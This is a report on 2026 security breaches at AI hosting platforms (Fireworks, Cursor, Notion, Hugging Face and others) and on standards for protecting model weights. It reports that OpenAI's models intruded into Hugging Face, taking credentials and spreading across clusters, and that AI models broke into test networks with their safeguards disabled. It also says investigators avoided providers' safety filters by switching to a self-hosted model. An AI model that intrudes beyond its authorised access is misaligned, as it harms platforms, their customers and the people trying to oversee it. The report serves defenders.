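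Fireworks's repairs mostly concerned access. According to 杨, the company replaced the compromised credentials and service accounts, removed excessive permissions and restricted access to its storage and analysis systems. It closed some network routes and strengthened its logging. It paused batch inference, which processes large sets of prompts together, and customers' own dataset uploads and downloads. It moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra protection for storage and network traffic. Fireworks said it had detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and had seen no successful intrusion into customer-facing systems after 25 October.

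### How the damage reached Uber, Cursor and Notion

Uber, Cursor (a coding company) and Notion (a workplace software company) each traced an incident of its own to Fireworks. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

Uber had built a cloud environment for sharing data with Fireworks. On 7 October, an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read drivers' licence details there. This did not trigger Uber's alerts, presumably because the activity looked like a supplier's normal work. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection.

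Fireworks discovered that its credentials were being misused the day before the attacker read Uber's data. Immediately warning every customer that had given Fireworks access might have prevented the theft, although Fireworks may not yet have known which credentials the intruder had. Uber's notices list about 7,870 people in three US states, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), but Uber has not given a total. Uber has found no misuse of the data so far (Bureau of AI, *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*).

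Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes a storage bucket that the company used to share training data with Fireworks. Cursor had given Fireworks a read-only key to the bucket. The attacker obtained that key and copied records of users' sessions with coding agents, mostly from 2025.

A small number of the records contained passwords and other credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's business software, and from there reached old source code, customer support messages and more credentials. On 29 October, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplies extensions to Cursor's users. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

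Read-only access had therefore protected the bucket only from changes. Encrypting the bucket would probably not have helped, because Fireworks needed to read the records and its key would normally have come with permission to decrypt them. Removing the credentials from the records before sharing them would have stopped the attack from spreading this way.

Cursor has since cancelled the key, replaced the credentials used in its internal systems and stopped sending work to Fireworks. Where possible, it now also restricts the networks from which suppliers can use its credentials. This prevents a thief from using a stolen key on their own computer, though the key may still work from a compromised machine at the supplier.

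Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November about a small set of stolen data, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data. Notion then found transcripts of chats with its AI assistant in the affected data, from under 1% of its customers' workspaces (Notion, 2026). Most transcripts were not labelled with their author or workspace, but users may have typed names or passwords into the chats.

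Deleting the data on 4 November could not remove any copy that someone had already taken. According to KIberblick, Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain Notion's data, but Notion learned during the investigation that Fireworks had retained it.

Fireworks AI also tells customers publicly that it does not store prompts or responses for open models unless they opt in. Bot Mutiny reports that, after the breach, the company said it had found no impact on its main service for running models. Both statements might be true if the transcripts came from a different service. Notion had used Fireworks to sort chats into categories as well as to answer users, and Fireworks may have handled the sorting jobs differently. Even then, what happened to Notion's data would not have matched the promise in its contract.

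Dragos's baited prompts could have missed this, since a stored transcript can sit untouched until a thief finds it.

### Why criminals want access to models

Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a criminal group that resells access to language models, a practice security companies call *LLMjacking*. The thief steals a company's key to a model service and sells use of that service to others while the company pays the bill.

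Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that Google's Mandiant investigators handled that year. Greig reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and that some reached $1 million before they cut off the attackers' access. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and pass the stolen access to others, who sell it.

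*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that one reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and that Google believes it relies on stolen keys. A thousand subscribers would bring in $60,000 a month, less than some victims lost in a day. The business can still be profitable because the reseller doesn't pay for the computing.

In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Wiz researchers Read and McCarthy (2026) describe two keys that thieves obtained through a breach at an unnamed hosting or software company. Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft. For the next few days the keys received only a trickle of requests, apparently to check that they still worked.

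Four days after the first test, someone used one of the keys to send about 800,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock over 30 hours. About 90% succeeded, and three-quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models. The key's owner then shut off access.

The owner could have avoided nearly all the charges by cancelling the key at any time in those first four days. An owner cannot wait that long to stop a checkpoint theft, because the thief may have the whole file within minutes.

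Keys are also easier to sell than most checkpoints. A buyer can use a stolen key immediately, and it may give access to some of the best models available. Running a stolen checkpoint requires expensive GPUs, and few people would want a model that a clinic had fine-tuned for its own paperwork. This probably explains why the October attackers concentrated on stored secrets. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would have different priorities.

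Some attackers may also have wanted to copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. OpenCode and Command Code, which make AI coding tools, attributed their October incidents to attempted *distillation*, which is training a new model on another model's answers. Encrypting the original model's checkpoint does not prevent this, because the attacker needs only the answers.

### Lightning AI and the October attacks

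Read and McCarthy counted nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and added three more in the first days of November. They found no single flaw or supplier connecting the attacks. The public reports described intruders who searched for customers' stored settings, especially any that gave access to AI models.

One of the nine was Lightning AI, which hosts tools for building and training models. In a published notice, the company attributed the incident, which Read and McCarthy date to 15 October, to someone gaining access to credentials. Lightning had already suffered a *supply-chain attack*, in which criminals tamper with software that other people install. Read and McCarthy mention both events but don't say that the supply-chain attack led to the October incident.

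Another incident, at NVIDIA's Brev service, may have exposed the keys to customers' virtual machines. A thief with such a key could copy the weights of any model running on the machine.

Zeabur, which hosts applications, published a full account of its breach and is closing because of the breach. Several other platforms had released few technical details by the end of October. Read and McCarthy work for a company that sells protection against such attacks, but their list is based mainly on the platforms' own notices.

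### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and that they had broken into four accounts on four public services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion, which compromised the platform itself.

The models entered Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine used to process uploads. They gained control of that machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud services and computing clusters, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services.

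Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it checked the software packages it distributes and found them clean. These checks helped establish that downloads were safe, but they could not show whether the intruder had read customers' private models. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected any partner or customer data.

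To contain the intrusion, the company closed the routes that had let the dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. The attack had spread over a weekend, and a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

The investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

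The intrusion resembled Wiz's 2024 test, except that the hostile code came in a dataset instead of a model. A platform has to isolate every program that opens customers' files, including those that prepare a dataset for display or training.

Blame for a cloud breach can be hard to assign. Early reports suggested that the models had also hacked Modal, a platform that runs customers' code. Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's own systems were intact and that a Modal customer had left a service open to the public. Stronger separation between Modal's tenants would not have prevented that mistake.

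### Four smaller cases

In August 2026, hackers were exploiting a critical flaw in MLflow, an open-source program that records training runs and catalogues models. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the flaw let outsiders make an MLflow server send requests to internal addresses and return sensitive information. The server acted as a confused deputy, because outsiders used it to reach systems they could not reach themselves.

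Many companies run MLflow themselves, so this was not a breach of one hosting company. But an MLflow server often has permission to read the storage that holds the models in its catalogue. Anyone who steals the server's cloud credentials could then download those models in readable form, unless decrypting them requires a key that the server cannot use.

In 2023, Wiz found that Microsoft researchers had published a link for downloading open-source AI models with an access token that covered their entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords and internal messages. The token also let anyone with the link modify files, so someone could have added malicious code to the models that others were downloading.

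Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it and said the account contained no customer data. Azure's default encryption did not protect the files, because the link carried permission to read them. A token limited to the folder of public models, with an early expiry date, would have prevented the exposure.

In January 2024, someone posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, which can help trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

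The leak did not require a security flaw, since Mistral had given the model to the customer. Keeping the weights inside attested hardware would have made the leak harder, provided the customer's employees could not extract them. Mistral could also have kept the model on its own servers and let the customer send requests to it.

Data can also reach the wrong customer without an intruder. In September 2025, Google discovered that a fault in Vertex AI had sent some answers from models made by other companies to the wrong recipients. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) describes the number of misdirected answers as limited and says the fault did not affect Google's own models. The fault exposed no model weights. Encrypting stored files could not have protected the answers, because the system delivered them in readable form as the models generated them.

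### Where encryption might have helped

The last column below is an inference from how each incident happened.

| Case | First access | Credential used | What the intruder reached | Could encryption at rest have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, first intrusion | Unexplained | Fireworks's internal credentials | Secrets and billing data; probably datasets and incomplete models | Only if those credentials lacked permission to decrypt |
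| Fireworks, second intrusion | A cloud provider's breach | Not disclosed | More customer data | Possibly, if the files were encrypted and the development machines could not use the keys |
| Uber | Fireworks | Fireworks's credentials for Uber's cloud | Drivers' licence details | Little, because Fireworks needed to read the data |
| Cursor | Fireworks | A storage key, then credentials in the stolen records | Coding sessions, old source code, support messages | Little at the first step, for the same reason |
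| Notion | Fireworks | Not disclosed | Chat transcripts | Unclear, but keeping no transcripts would have worked |
| Hugging Face | A malicious dataset | Cloud and cluster credentials | Internal datasets and service credentials | Only if decryption required a permission that the stolen credentials lacked |
| Lightning AI | Access to credentials | Not specified | Not itemised by Read and McCarthy | Impossible to judge |
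| MLflow | A software flaw | The server's cloud credentials | Credentials and other secrets | Only for files the server had no permission to decrypt |
| Microsoft | A public link | The token in the link | 38 TB exposed, with no known theft | Ordinary encryption did not; requiring separate permission to use the key could have |
| Mistral | A customer's employee | The employee's own access | A complete model | No, because the customer had permission to use it |

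The only complete model known to have leaked in these cases is Mistral's, and the person who leaked it already had access.

### Thefts that never become public

These few cases can't show how often intruders steal models from hosted platforms. Nobody publishes the number of platforms that had no intrusion, and a company that discovers a theft may tell only the affected customer.

Early notices can also be wrong. Fireworks initially found no evidence of access to models or datasets but reported such access a month later. Notion at first believed that the intruders had taken only test data. A tenant that receives a reassuring notice in the first week should check again after the investigation.

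The kind of theft also affects whether anyone notices it. A stolen API key eventually leads to an unusual bill, but a stolen checkpoint can run on the thief's own machines without sending anything back to its owner. If criminals stole 100 API keys and 100 checkpoints, and the owners discovered 80 of the key thefts but only 10 of the checkpoint thefts, checkpoints would make up about 11% of the known thefts when their true share was half.

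Nobody knows how often breaches are detected. A model's owner could improve its chances of detecting one by logging large downloads and every use of a decryption key, and by keeping those logs where an intruder on the platform can't delete them.

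## What security standards and rules require

The known thefts are too few to show how much protection a checkpoint needs. Security standards are also evidence, because they record what experienced defenders think is enough, and some of those defenders know of attacks that never became public. Most of these standards are meant for a large AI developer guarding its own weights, and few are binding.

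### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and includes a method only if there was evidence of its use in a real attack or enough experts vouched for it.

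Encryption at rest directly addresses only a few of the 38 attack routes, such as physical access to a data centre. Others include exposed passwords, unreported software flaws, eavesdropping on the signals that equipment gives off, and bribery. Another is an extra copy with weaker protection, which lets a thief avoid the security around the main copy.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. Experts scored how likely each class was to succeed with each attack method against an average technology company with only basic security. Bribing or persuading an employee scored 1 out of 5 for the two weakest classes, meaning a chance of at most 20%. It scored 4 (60–80%) for the class that includes criminal gangs and 5 for the most capable states. These scores are rough summaries of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest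 attackers.

### Five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SLs). Each level should stop one class of attacker and any weaker ones, and adds to the measures of the level below. The measures are guidance, not a certification standard.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Stored weights and keys | Copies | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption | No limit, but a log of access | Nothing specific |
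| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | At least 256-bit encryption; keys in a key management service | Only on servers; the owner prevents or searches for stray copies | Nothing specific |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disgruntled employees | Machines for weights and keys that no other organisation shares | A few central locations; at most 20 people able to make copies | Staff work through interfaces that make copying hard |
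| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | Physically separate storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data | Only in these protected sites | Confidential computing, with a key that never leaves the protected hardware |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A fully isolated network or special hardware; no way to recover a lost key | At most 50 GB a month of data may leave an isolated network | Special hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but not output its weights |

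For encryption, the biggest change in RAND's security levels comes between SL1 and SL2. A checkpoint that the storage service decrypts for any permitted caller can meet SL1 but not SL2, however strong its cipher. At SL2, RAND wants the decryption keys to require their own authentication, so that protection doesn't rest on access permissions alone.

Above SL2, most of the extra effort goes into limiting copies of the weights and the ways people and software can reach them. RAND also asks for independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would hold after every other layer had failed. A storage permission and a key permission held by the same service identity would not count as two layers, because anyone who steals the identity gets both.

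The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, although RAND considered it not ready for production in mid-2024. SL4 also requires confidential computing to resist physical attacks, which GPU products did not do at the time. The 2025 attacks through memory slots showed that server processors were also vulnerable to physical attacks.

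For the special hardware at SL5, RAND specifies "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. This looks like a mistake, because that standard has only four levels.

### Limits on outgoing data

One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code on a server that can send out only 400 KB an hour. That is about 3.5 GB a year, so copying out the 140 GB checkpoint from the earlier examples would take about 40 years.

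The limit is much weaker if an attacker controls many accounts. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. One account would need 83 years to remove a 1 TB model. Fifty hijacked accounts would need 20 months, or five months if the attacker took a compressed copy with 4 bits per weight instead of 16. RAND advises owners to assume a thief would accept 4 bits.

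Adapters are too small for limits on outgoing data to protect them. An adapter 1/256 the size of a 140 GB model is about 550 MB, which an attacker could copy out in eight weeks even at 400 KB an hour. Such limits therefore suit a company guarding one enormous model better than a clinic with a small adapter. Even for large models, the experts disagreed about the limits. Some called them very effective, while others called them useless and disruptive.

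### A draft standard for the highest level

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants leading developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The group's first draft, version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to counter an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

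Decryption keys would stay in a secure part of each AI chip that the host computer can't read. Weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. Two people would have to authorise sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, for example by each holding part of a secret.

Machines that handle weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility and running only signed software. Hardware would cap how fast data could leave, and larger transfers would travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They have not yet decided what the cap should be.

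Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can't enforce memory isolation alone, because it depends on the protected environment of the server's main processor. An attacker might also combine many permitted operations to leak the weights piece by piece. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, proposes dedicated hardware for settings where confidential computing is not secure enough, which suggests that the problem was still unsolved then.

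The draft is not binding. An ordinary hosted platform could not comply with it, because it bars outside connections to the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that uses its best models internally to automate AI research.

### Government guidance and law

Government advice is less detailed. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in four countries, recommends encrypting weights at rest and keeping the keys in a *hardware security module*, a device built to use keys without revealing them. The agencies also advise owners to store archived models and their keys separately, and to require two people for access to weights.

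A platform could follow the advice on encryption and still leave a checkpoint unsecured, because storing a key in a hardware module doesn't limit who can use the key to decrypt a file.

NSA's guidance is voluntary. It is meant to help defence contractors and owners of US national security systems, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. NSA excludes organisations that use AI systems deployed by others, so the guidance probably does not apply to a tenant like the clinic.

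RAND's online list of 19 controls for model weights is also voluntary. Five of the controls call for encryption, but none specifies who should hold the keys or how to separate tenants. Another calls for regular backups to help prevent theft, which is odd because backups help an owner recover a lost model, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure that these models have adequate cybersecurity. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its measures for unreleased weights include 256-bit encryption, decryption only into temporary memory and, where appropriate, confidential computing.

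California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. The law doesn't prescribe encryption or a particular security level.

### What developers aim for

Developers' published policies have set targets below SL5. In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it adopted a security standard meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers. The company described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, but did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted it. The standard resembles SL3 but falls short of it on insiders, whom RAND includes among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

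Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used the same scale directly, recommending SL2 for models with certain dangerous capabilities and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These levels were targets for models that reach those thresholds and did not describe how secure existing models were.

Estimates of what companies have achieved are vaguer. Many of the experts in the 2024 interviews understood that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief as contributors, though the two do not necessarily endorse the whole draft. But a plan to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 implies that its authors think no leading developer has reached that level yet.

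### What applies to a tenant's model

The EU and Californian rules on weights would not cover the clinic's fine-tuned model, which is far too small. Privacy law may require the clinic and its platform to protect patient records, but the model's protection as an asset depends mainly on the contract. The clinic could still use the security levels as a checklist. In the table below, the last column is an inference from the platform designs described earlier, except in the last row, where it gives RAND's view.

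| Measure | Level | Could a tenant on a shared platform meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption at rest | SL2 | Usually, by default |
| Keys that require separate authentication | SL2 | Often, with its own wrapping key and few identities allowed to use it |
| Control over every copy | SL2 | Partly, because copies may reach caches and disks that it can't inspect |
| No machines shared with other organisations | SL3 | Only by renting whole machines, and the storage may still be shared |
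| No outside service with access to the weights | SL3 | No, because the platform has to load the model, though confidential computing could narrow its access |
| Physically separate storage with limited output | SL4 | Probably not on a standard cloud service |

A tenant on an ordinary shared platform therefore probably cannot get above SL2, however it manages its keys. Some platforms may not support even SL2. At that level, production systems should install security updates within 21 days, but many of the GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis tested patched monthly or less often.

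A platform can usually show a customer an audit report, often a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm checks the platform's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria set broad aims, such as restricting access to data, and the accompanying guidance mentions encryption and the protection of keys. The company running the platform chooses its own controls, and neither the criteria nor the guidance requires a separate key for each tenant. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also tests how they worked over a period of months.

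In the 1,000-tenant example, a platform could get a clean report even if one service identity can use every tenant's key, because the auditor might find that the company restricts and logs the use of that identity as it claims to. The full report is more useful to a tenant than the badge on the platform's website because it describes the systems the auditor examined and lists any failed tests.

### AI attackers and the age of the levels

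The levels are based on the assumption that difficult attacks need skilled people and a lot of money. A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives reason to doubt this. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No AI model had completed the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

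Nobody had planted a way into the harder network, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's security design had been reviewed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, which an amateur could afford.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. All 12 attempts were also on the same network, so a perfect score there doesn't establish a success rate for other networks.

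Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded to the AISI result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

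The safeguards that AISI turned off would hinder someone using the public version, but a thief with a copy of the weights could remove them. Attackers may also get similar abilities from open-weight models. In 2025, these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and AISI later found a narrower gap. AISI cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps.

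RAND's lists of measures may be out of date even if its definitions still hold. SL1 means stopping amateurs, whatever tools they have, and the measures listed for it are a 2024 estimate of what that takes. If an amateur can now buy hours of expert-level hacking for $50, those measures may no longer be enough. RAND expected to have to correct the lists over time. A customer whose platform advertises SL3 should therefore ask whether the provider has followed the 2024 list or has tested its defences against current AI models.

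Measures that depend on the defender acting quickly will probably become outdated first. Three weeks is a long time to leave a known flaw unpatched if a model can take over a network in an afternoon. A rule that a service identity may decrypt only one tenant's files should last longer, because an attacker who steals that identity gets the same rights regardless of skill. But a more skilful attacker is more likely to find a flaw in the key service or reach the machine where the weights are already decrypted.
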